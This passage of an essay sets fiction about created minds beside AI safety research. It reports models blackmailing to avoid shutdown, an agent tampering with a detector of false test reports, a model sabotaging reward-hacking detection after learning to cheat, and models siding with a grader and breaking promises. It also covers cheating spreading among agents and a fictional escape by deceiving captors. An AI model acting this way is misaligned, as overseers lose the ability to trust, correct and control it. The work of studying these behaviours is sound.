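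A film can influence what people expect even if, as some defenders say, nobody claims it is true. A summary in *Seq Rerun: The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing* explains that authors invent and select events for the purposes of fiction, so the events aren't a representative sample of anything in the real world. If Daniel had followed Julie's advice and his successors had created a contented mind after a thousand uneventful years, the outcome would have been better, but *Interzone* might not have published the story. Authors have good reason to choose plots in which something goes wrong, so the fact that all four makers lose control is little evidence that real ones would.

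Details make a story's events easier to picture and so more believable, but each one also adds a way for the story to be wrong as a forecast. Suppose a plot has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. A reader who has followed a character through all six may find it hard to believe that the full sequence is unlikely.

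The same reasoning applies to anyone who dismisses a danger because it sounds like a film, since being used in a film doesn't make a danger less likely.

A defender of the stories can reply that they help test general claims, as philosophers' invented cases do. Daniel can freeze his world at any time, but he loses control of it because he can't tell when to freeze it. Even if no one ever makes a private universe, his case shows that it's unsafe to assume a maker with that power can't lose control.

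This defence works only if the case makes sense, so it doesn't cover the fall of Elysium. An author can also make a bad assumption look safe, or a safe one look foolish, by choosing the outcome. A story can therefore give engineers a reason to check an assumption, but they still have to check it using real systems.

### AI models that have read the stories

Unlike the Phites in "Crystal Nights", a language model may have been trained on the story itself. If most of the AI systems described in its training data turn against people, the model might learn that this is how an AI behaves and act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

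Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion weights, changing only what each version read about AI:

- One version learned from ordinary web text.
- Another learned from the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
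- A third read ordinary text plus documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The last read ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that faced the same kinds of situations and behaved well.

Other AI models wrote the extra documents in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The team then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team left the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to situations they didn't cover.

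| What the model read | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios | Covered scenarios after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the team also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

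The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51 per cent suggests little preference for misbehaviour. After post-training, the version trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it.

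Bad examples did more damage when they came late in training. When the team added them in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent of the time on the held-back scenarios. Post-training reduced the 74 per cent to 43 per cent, still worse than the 34 per cent for ordinary text.

These results are good evidence that text about AI can affect how a model answers questions about what an AI should do. They don't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter also removed factual discussion of AI. The team also tried training models on public-domain novels with kind AI characters added, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. The novels helped much less than the documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a novel is plot and scenery. If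 that is the reason, a few novels about rebellious AI might not do much harm either, though the team didn't test that.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Choosing between two answers is also very different from acting. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a stronger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy was trained on neither set. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, but gave them no safety training.

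On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together. In chat-based tests, the two trained on extra documents generally behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. The one trained on documents about badly behaved AI even scored better on a test of concern for human well-being, although it was more likely to blackmail someone in another test. When the models acted as agents, their average scores were about the same.

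OpenAI's researchers suggest that training a model on either good or bad examples of alignment may make the subject more prominent to it. They had no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes helped more than good ones. The experiment used only one kind of document and added it at only one stage, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from varied documents throughout training. But it weakens the claim that a model will act out whatever it has read about AI.

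In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude did this because its safety training, which was mostly chat, hadn't prepared it to act as an agent in such a situation. It therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. The researchers think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

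They tested this by changing the name of the AI in a similar scenario. The model behaved worse when the AI wasn't called Claude, which suggests that its safety training had become tied to a particular character. They also trained models on stories about admirable AI characters and documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Together, these cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many simply described difficult conversations with users. In experiments with smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards.

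The claim about science fiction got a lot of attention. The Next Web (2026) quoted Anthropic as blaming the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments show only that stories about AI behaving well can reduce blackmail, and a treatment can work without reversing the original cause. To find out whether science fiction was responsible, Anthropic would have to train a model without it and give that model the same test.

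It isn't clear why stories worked for Anthropic when they did little for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories explained what the characters were thinking and why they acted. Kutasov and colleagues found elsewhere that examples with careful moral reasoning reduced misbehaviour much more than examples that only showed the right action. They aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind AI characters might have worked.

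### What stories say about people

Current models may not see themselves as the kind of AI in these stories. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's concern that this could change. Once models start to see themselves as superhuman, they may draw on human writing about superhuman AI, which appears to be far more negative than writing about ordinary assistants.

The four works also contain much human cruelty, especially Kidder's and Lump's. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) studied whether descriptions of people affect how a model treats them. They trained copies of a language model on sets of documents about the same everyday uses of AI. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another.

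The model that had read about exploitative users became suspicious of people in general. In one game, it started with $10 and could send some to another player, who would receive three times that amount and decide how much to return. It sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In another simulation, five AI agents shared a limited resource. Adding one suspicious model to four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to use up the resource within a year, and each time the suspicious model had privately planned to mislead the others.

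A second language model mostly showed the same effects, though it didn't reproduce every result of the money game. Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI had different effects, so models seem to learn different things from reading about AI and reading about people. Kumar and colleagues used thousands of documents that all made the same point, and didn't test fiction. A few stories about cruel makers, among millions of other descriptions of people, would probably have a much weaker effect.

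Even if such stories do some harm, removing them may not be the best remedy. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than filtering out discussion of AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and decides against it. A model trained without any accounts of AI betraying people would have little information about what it was supposed to avoid.

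## Do selection and training produce traits nobody asked for?

In "Crystal Nights", Julie warns Daniel that he might face a trade-off, but neither of them has any data. Researchers now have some, from observing programs they have bred inside computers since 1990 and, more recently, from controlled tests on AI models during and after training.

### Parasites in a sealed computer

In 1990 Tom Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, a small world of self-copying programs. Biologists have only life on Earth to study, and he wanted a second example. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he wrote a single ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. He released it into a block of memory he called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions.

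The copies competed for memory and processor time. Random errors made some offspring differ from their parents, and when memory filled up, a routine called the reaper killed old or faulty programs to make room. Ray neither set the programs a test nor chose which ones survived. He thought selection by a designer could never be as creative as selection without one, because creatures left to themselves would find ways of exploiting one another that no designer would think of.

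Parasites soon appeared. They were about 45 instructions long and had lost their copying code, so they couldn't reproduce alone. Instead, they used the copying code of a neighbouring host. Tierra's programs couldn't write in each other's memory, but they could run each other's code. To jump to another piece of code, a program gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the system searches outward through memory for the matching pattern. If the program has no copying code, the nearest match may be in a neighbour. Parasites were also shorter than their hosts, so they had less to copy.

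Hosts immune to parasites evolved next, followed by hyper-parasites that took processor time from the parasites. The smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger*. Ray told the magazine he'd had no idea he would get so many types.

He had wanted diversity, so he counted the parasites as a success. But they also fit Hendrycks's prediction that competition favours whatever spreads, even when it harms others. Programs did well in the soup if they copied themselves quickly in a crowded space, and living off a neighbour was a good way to do that.

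Ray worried about escape before he started. He first considered letting the creatures live directly in the memory of an isolated computer, but programs evolving in a real machine's language might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate, because their code would keep changing. So he ran them on a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine nobody has built, with its own language of 32 instructions. The real computer treated the creatures only as data, so they were no more dangerous than a text file. He also had the practical reason that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, so evolution might never have got going.

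Daniel's Phites also live entirely inside a simulated world, but they escape through a laboratory he connects to it. He connects it because he wants the Phites to work for him. Ray only wanted to watch his creatures, so he had no reason to give them a laboratory.

### Getting what the test measured

Engineers who breed programs usually do set a test, called a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate and so determines which ones reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories about this kind of work and about open-ended worlds like Ray's. In many of them, the researchers found they had asked for something quite different from what they wanted.

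In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. He hoped they would walk, so he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved into tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to settle on the ground before he began measuring.

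The other story is more relevant to a maker who wants to control a population. Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system based on the same idea as Tierra, in which programs that perform certain tasks get to run faster and so reproduce faster. To study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, he needed their reproduction speed to stay level. He had the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant reproduced faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

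The organisms' speed of reproduction stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, went back to the population and reproduced quickly.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms began performing the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time. One that did so half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds in the main population and removing any organism that was faster than its ancestors.

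None of these organisms knew that a test existed. Mutants that happened to stop when they met certain inputs survived, and the others were deleted. Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment involves a model that understands what its trainers are scoring, but Avida shows that a population can come to behave differently under test without that understanding. If Daniel had deleted ungrateful Phites, he might have ended up with creatures that acted grateful whenever he was looking, even if none of them understood why.

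Ofria's final remedy worked because he cared about speed and could measure it where it mattered, but a breeder who cares about gratitude cannot measure it that way.

Stories like these can't show how common such surprises are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprises, then chose these 32 from 90 submissions. Researchers whose creatures simply learned to walk, as intended, had nothing to submit.

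### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Sims and Ofria relied on random mutations to produce useful changes. In the self-rewriting coding agents built since 2025, a language model proposes the changes instead. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one of the first. The system keeps an archive that starts with a single agent. In each round it chooses parents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each parent reviews records of tasks it failed and changes its own code to produce a child, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. A child that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores poorly, because a weak agent may have strong descendants.

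After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents developed finer tools for editing files and a habit of making several attempts and choosing between them. The researchers had asked for better coding without specifying how to achieve it, so these traits were unplanned too, though welcome.

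Some agents also claimed to have run tests they hadn't run. The researchers tried to breed this out by scoring agents on how rarely they made such claims. One agent went on making them but got a perfect score by tampering with the system for detecting them, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers caught it by reading back through its ancestors' code, since the archive preserves every version of every agent. Daniel would have needed a similar record of the Phites who learned to improve their own brains, but those Phites wrote very little down.

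This small demonstration didn't measure how often such a population would cheat. The language model never changed, so anything the agents inherited was in the code around it. The researchers also kept control of the breeding, since the agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive.

Later systems give up some of that control. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a parent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in a newer design, Hyperagents, the procedure for modifying agents can itself be modified. Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control over reproduction to select for whatever evades it, so it matters a lot which parts of the process the agents can reach.

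### How training spreads a trait it doesn't reward

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait's average level then changes according to an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. They treat all the answers a model might give as the population. For a trait that anyone can recognize from the answer itself, such as flattery:

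change in T = Cov(ω, s)

- s is how much of the trait an answer shows.
- T is the average of s over all the model's possible answers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one.
- ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.
- Cov is the covariance: the average of ω × s minus the average of ω times the average of s. It is positive if answers that show more of the trait tend to become more likely.

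After the step, each answer's probability is its old probability times ω, so the new average of the trait s is the old average of ω × s. The new probabilities must add up to one, so the old average of ω is 1. The change in the average of s is therefore the covariance of ω and s.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it flatters. Flattering answers happen to be correct slightly more often, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.12 on average and that of the other answers by 0.92. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.40 × 1.12, or 44.8 per cent. If every later step had the same effect, it would reach about 83 per cent after ten steps.

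Price's full equation has a second term for cases where the trait score of the same answer changes. This can happen if researchers measure a trait by a model's internal activity, because training may rearrange that activity.

The Price equation requires no assumptions about genes, unlike the breeder's formula for correlated traits, and it holds exactly for any training step. But this generality means it can't forecast a training run, because nobody knows ω until the step is over.

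Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a very small language model, with half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about what another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on giving the right answer. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then gave the trained models hints that were always wrong. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models from the 10 and 25 per cent runs, and from a run without hints, ignored them.

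This makes sense because a model that can't do the sum gains by following hints that are right more than 25 per cent of the time, the success rate of guessing between four options. The equation accounted for the change closely, and its final estimate was within 0.033 of the measured value on a scale where 1 would mean complete dependence on the hint. It also tracked 15 features inside a somewhat larger model. These models are tiny by current standards, and trusting hints that are usually right isn't sinister. But the model learned a habit that failed badly when the hints changed, even though the reward was correct in every case.

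Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what will earn a reward.

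The argument depends on how often each strategy gets reinforced. In an invented example, each reinforcement multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01, and training lasts 1,000 steps. If every step uses the same environment, a habit that works only there and a general strategy of seeking reward both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit gets only ten reinforcements and grows by about 10 per cent, while the general strategy still gets all 1,000.

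An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same prediction. There, even a strategy that is very rare at first can take over if training is varied enough. This is awkward for AI companies because varied training is also a standard remedy for narrow habits. For example, the agent that ran to the coin's old location would have done better if the coin had moved around during training.

### Working for the grader

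Scores alone can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that only pursues high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. These taught one copy that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and taught a second copy the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had been taught the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference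 over the leadership's.

The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against the leadership, users or a made-up European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

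In a more consequential test than the one on quotation marks, the researchers had the model promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool. The model then found that it needed the tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
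| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader valued dishonest success changed little. Believing that the grader valued honesty made the model keep its word, but that effect could disappear if someone changes the grader or the model concludes that no one is grading.

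A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. But on two of the four main coding tests the rise over training was small or uncertain, and the researchers don't know why. They also studied only one training run, which lacked the safety training that a released model gets. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 post by a blogger writing as vigji, tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after this kind of training. Perhaps the effect depends on the amount or variety of reinforcement learning, as the mathematics would suggest, but one failed replication on a different model can't show that.

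Højmark and colleagues had more consistent results with models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. They measured how far a model's choice of coding style shifted towards what it believed the grader wanted. After this training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### From cheating to sabotage

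Learning to cheat can change much more than how a model writes code. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it with rewards on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating.

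The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans, and in its private reasoning it sometimes described hostile goals while giving the user a reassuring answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

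Nobody had rewarded the model for sabotage. The researchers think it had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthened the rest. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

An animal breeder mostly has to accept the correlation between two traits. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed one with a few words, because the link depended on how the model interpreted the cheating. Trainers therefore have a means of control that Daniel and Kidder didn't, although they would need to know about the cheating before they could change how the model interprets it.

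Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, produced a model that behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating. The problem was more likely to arise in this experiment than in normal training, because the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded. The results show what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but not how often a model would learn to cheat unaided.

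### Cheating that spreads between agents

These studies followed one model at a time, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, looked at what agents learn from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost certainly broken the rules.

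Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Later, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

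Catching the cheat helped, but it didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each piece of work and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the rejected cheats in the record, and 59 of 172 still copied them. The acceptance label seems to work as permission. Rejection removes that permission, but agents can still learn from the cheat how to pass a test that honest work can't pass.

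Warnings from honest agents could prevent most of the cheating if they came early enough. In teams with one cheater whose work carried no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In a separate experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so agents don't always copy a cheating neighbour.

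The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and most of them ran on a single OpenAI model. Behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so how models rank may depend on the setting. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of fault.

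In "Microcosmic God", the young Neoterics learned from Kidder's punishments what he would tolerate, wrote a law based on it, and spread that law among themselves. Vaid's agents drew a similar conclusion from an automatic label. The Neoterics' law made them more obedient than Kidder had asked, while the agents' rule made them less obedient. Neither population needed to breed for the behaviour to spread.

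### Whether any of these systems has an aim of its own

In the stories, the traits that matter most are desires, such as the Phites' desire for children and the Neoterics' desire for orders. The experiments give good evidence that unplanned traits appear and spread, but much less evidence that any of these traits is a lasting aim.

| Experiment | What was under selection or training | What appeared unasked | How long it lasted |
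|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A population of programs | Parasites | Many generations, as hosts and parasites adapted to each other |
| Avida | A population of programs | Looking slow under test | Until Ofria changed how he measured speed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A population of agents around one unchanging model | False reports, and tampering with a check for them | In the agent's code, where descendants could inherit it |
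| Soubki and colleagues | One small model at a time | Following wrong hints | To the end of training |
| Højmark and colleagues | One model, at four stages | Siding with the grader | Grew during training |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | One model at a time | Sabotage and other misbehaviour | Survived ordinary safety training in agent tasks |
| Vaid | A population of agents, with no training | Copied cheating | Often carried over within a conversation, but seldom to a fresh agent |

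The Tierran parasites and Ofria's organisms can't have aims in any ordinary sense, since they are short lists of instructions that represent nothing about the future. Vaid's agents are far more capable, but their cheating depended mostly on what they had just read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39 per cent of the time.

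The late versions of o3 come closer, because they pursued the grader's approval across different tasks and changed their behaviour to get it. But that behaviour depended entirely on what they expected the grader to approve, so it is closer to obedience to the wrong party. Højmark and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The second kind would be much more like a Phite that thanked Daniel in order to survive.

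MacDiarmid and colleagues' model is the best example of a trait that resists correction. After safety training, it still misbehaved when acting as an agent, much as many Phites kept shaping beads after Daniel rewrote their instincts. But the misbehaviour took several forms in separate tests, and the researchers didn't show the model pursuing a single goal across tasks, whereas the Phites pursue one for thousands of years.

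Chance may also decide which traits appear. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model choose its own rewards, mostly for answers to questions about itself. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one kind professed love for the universe, and another praised its own answers as complete and well structured. There was no outside standard for a good answer to keep the runs from diverging. Zhong calls it a toy project. The Elysians likewise set no standard for the Lambertians, and could hardly have predicted that they would do science by dancing.

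A model with an aim of its own would also need a way to keep it, because further training could remove it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, that its answers might become training material and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model appears to believe it is protecting the aims its developers intended. The same reasoning could help a model protect unintended aims.

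## Can makers follow minds that think faster than they do?

The researchers who saw GLM-5.3 considering how its answers might shape its training could read the model's written reasoning and take as long as they liked over it. By the end of "Crystal Nights", Daniel can do neither, because his staff can't understand the improved Phites' language and the Phites live through a lifetime while he sits in a meeting.

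He can address the Phites' speed by freezing their world whenever he wants, but he has no similar remedy for their language.

### A century an hour

Egan writes that at full speed the Phites can think "millions of times faster" than their creators. Even at a cautious one million times faster, an hour outside gives them a million hours, or about 114 years.

| Time outside | Time for the Phites |
|---|---|
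| 1 second | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 12 hours, roughly how long the final experiments last | 1,400 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |

The Phites also outnumber Lucien's team, with about six thousand atomic physicists to his six. Combined with their speed, this means they do about a billion hours of physics for every hour his team does. Slowing Sapphire to a human pace would still leave six people trying to follow six thousand Phites.

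Stopping Sapphire at intervals would have worked better. A Phite century takes about 53 minutes outside. If Daniel had frozen Sapphire for a week after each century, the twelve hours of experiments would have taken about three months. Six physicists couldn't have studied a century's work in a week, but they could have checked where the Phites were pointing their instruments. Once the Phites began probing the chamber's surroundings, their targets included the computers they lived in.

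The block on the data link and the fusion alarm guarded against dangers that somebody on the staff had imagined, but nobody had imagined a private universe, because it depended on physics that people hadn't discovered. A pause doesn't require such foresight, so the ban on slowing Sapphire did more harm than any gap in the list of alarms. Lucien had been running Sapphire below full speed since the restart to give the monitoring software an advantage, because the software now understood less. Daniel gave up that advantage just as the Phites gained the means to act on the outside world.

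He says he doesn't want to spoil the experiments or grow old waiting for them. But he is in a hurry because he thinks he is in a race whose winner will rule everyone else, and that three months of reviews would give his rivals time to gain on him. He helped those rivals himself by licensing the crystal technology when he was almost certain that none of them could catch up.

### Humans as the fast minds

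A month after "Crystal Nights" appeared, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) told a similar story from the point of view of the created minds. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one every second. People realize that the pattern of bright and dim is a binary code, and after about six weeks they have a picture of 256 rows and 512 columns. Then the flickering stops for ten years, until the next picture begins.

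Physicists have ten years to think about each picture, which is plenty of time to invent theories of the world it might show. They test these theories on the next picture, and by the fifth, almost nothing surprises them.

The senders turn out to be slow, rather dim creatures who are running humanity inside a computer. Thousands of years into the message, they are still trying to teach people to say "rock". People have meanwhile worked out how such creatures probably evolved and how to persuade them. They decide that creatures so powerful and so stupid are dangerous, so they hide how clever they are, gain access to the creatures' network and get the creatures' laboratories to make machines that let people act at their own speed. This takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the creatures.

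Humanity in the essay runs about 60 billion times as fast as its captors, a much larger speed advantage than the Phites have. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the captors, who are simply showing a video.

Making humans the captives helps because readers of "Crystal Nights" mostly watch from Daniel's side, where the Phites' success looks like magic. In the essay, no individual needs to be cleverer than Einstein, because enough capable people with enough time can do things that would astonish anyone watching at normal speed. Readers who hope the humans escape will understand why a captive might keep quiet.

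Yudkowsky also draws a bolder conclusion, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

### Thinking while the experiment runs

Some people reply that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees, since a yes-or-no observation can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks human scientists come nowhere near that limit.

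An example adapted from the comments under *That Alien Message* shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a billion theories are equally likely at the start, and one yes-or-no observation arrives each day. A perfect reasoner halves the list every day and finds the right theory in 30 days. A weaker one who rules out only a quarter of the list each day needs about 72. The perfect reasoner finishes six weeks sooner, but thinking a million times faster wouldn't help either of them, because both have to wait for the next observation.

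A webcam supplies far more than one observation a day, but those observations also have to be relevant to the question. For an apple falling on Earth, Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would be considering Einstein's theory, not that it would necessarily prefer it. To decide between the theories, it would have to measure something else, such as the orbit of Mercury, which takes 88 days however fast the observer thinks.

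The strongest objection to the essay is that thinking can't replace experiments, and many experiments take time. The essay partly concedes this, since its humans learn a great deal from the captors' physics papers, depend on the captors' laboratories, and mostly spend the long waits in frozen storage. In the captors' time, persuading them takes about half an hour and learning to use their network takes five minutes, so most of the three days presumably goes on laboratory work and waiting for the post.

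"Crystal Nights" answers the objection by giving the Phites a laboratory where nearly everything happens quickly. A thousandth of a second feels like 17 minutes to a Phite, so a signal travelling at the speed of light to a laboratory 3,000 kilometres away and back would take more than five hours of Phite time. Daniel's laboratory is so close to the crystals that the Phites can't notice the delay. Single atoms and electrons also respond fast, and the microscope's many tips can work on different experiments at once.

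Daniel sees a limit to this when he considers buying the Phites time on a telescope. He realizes that even pointing it would take too long for them. If it took a minute, they would wait nearly two years, and a thirty-year space mission would last thirty million years for them. He wonders whether to give them astronomy books instead.

The Phites think at least a million times as fast as people, but even in the laboratory their discoveries don't come that much faster. Lucien estimates that they were forty or fifty years ahead of human physics when they left. If people would need between 150 and 200 years to get from the first experiments with atoms to that point, the Phites made discoveries a little over 100,000 times as fast. Egan also helps them by letting them do better with a vacuum chamber in a basement than physicists did with the 27-kilometre ring they needed to find the Higgs particle.

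The objection therefore shows that a mind can't learn everything by thinking, but a maker who has connected a fast mind to fast experiments gets little protection from it.

### How much AI can do between checks

Many AI research experiments run on computers and finish in minutes, though training a large model still takes weeks or longer. In this respect, the field is closer to Daniel's chamber than to a telescope. No current AI system does a century of thinking in an hour, but AI can do more and more work before a person needs to look at it.

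METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by what it calls a time horizon. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks at which it succeeds half the time. If that horizon is ten hours, the model may still finish such a task much sooner than a person would.

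Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models could manage about an hour's work in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with computer-checkable answers. A supervisor who looked only at finished tasks would now see several working days of human work at a time, up from about an hour.

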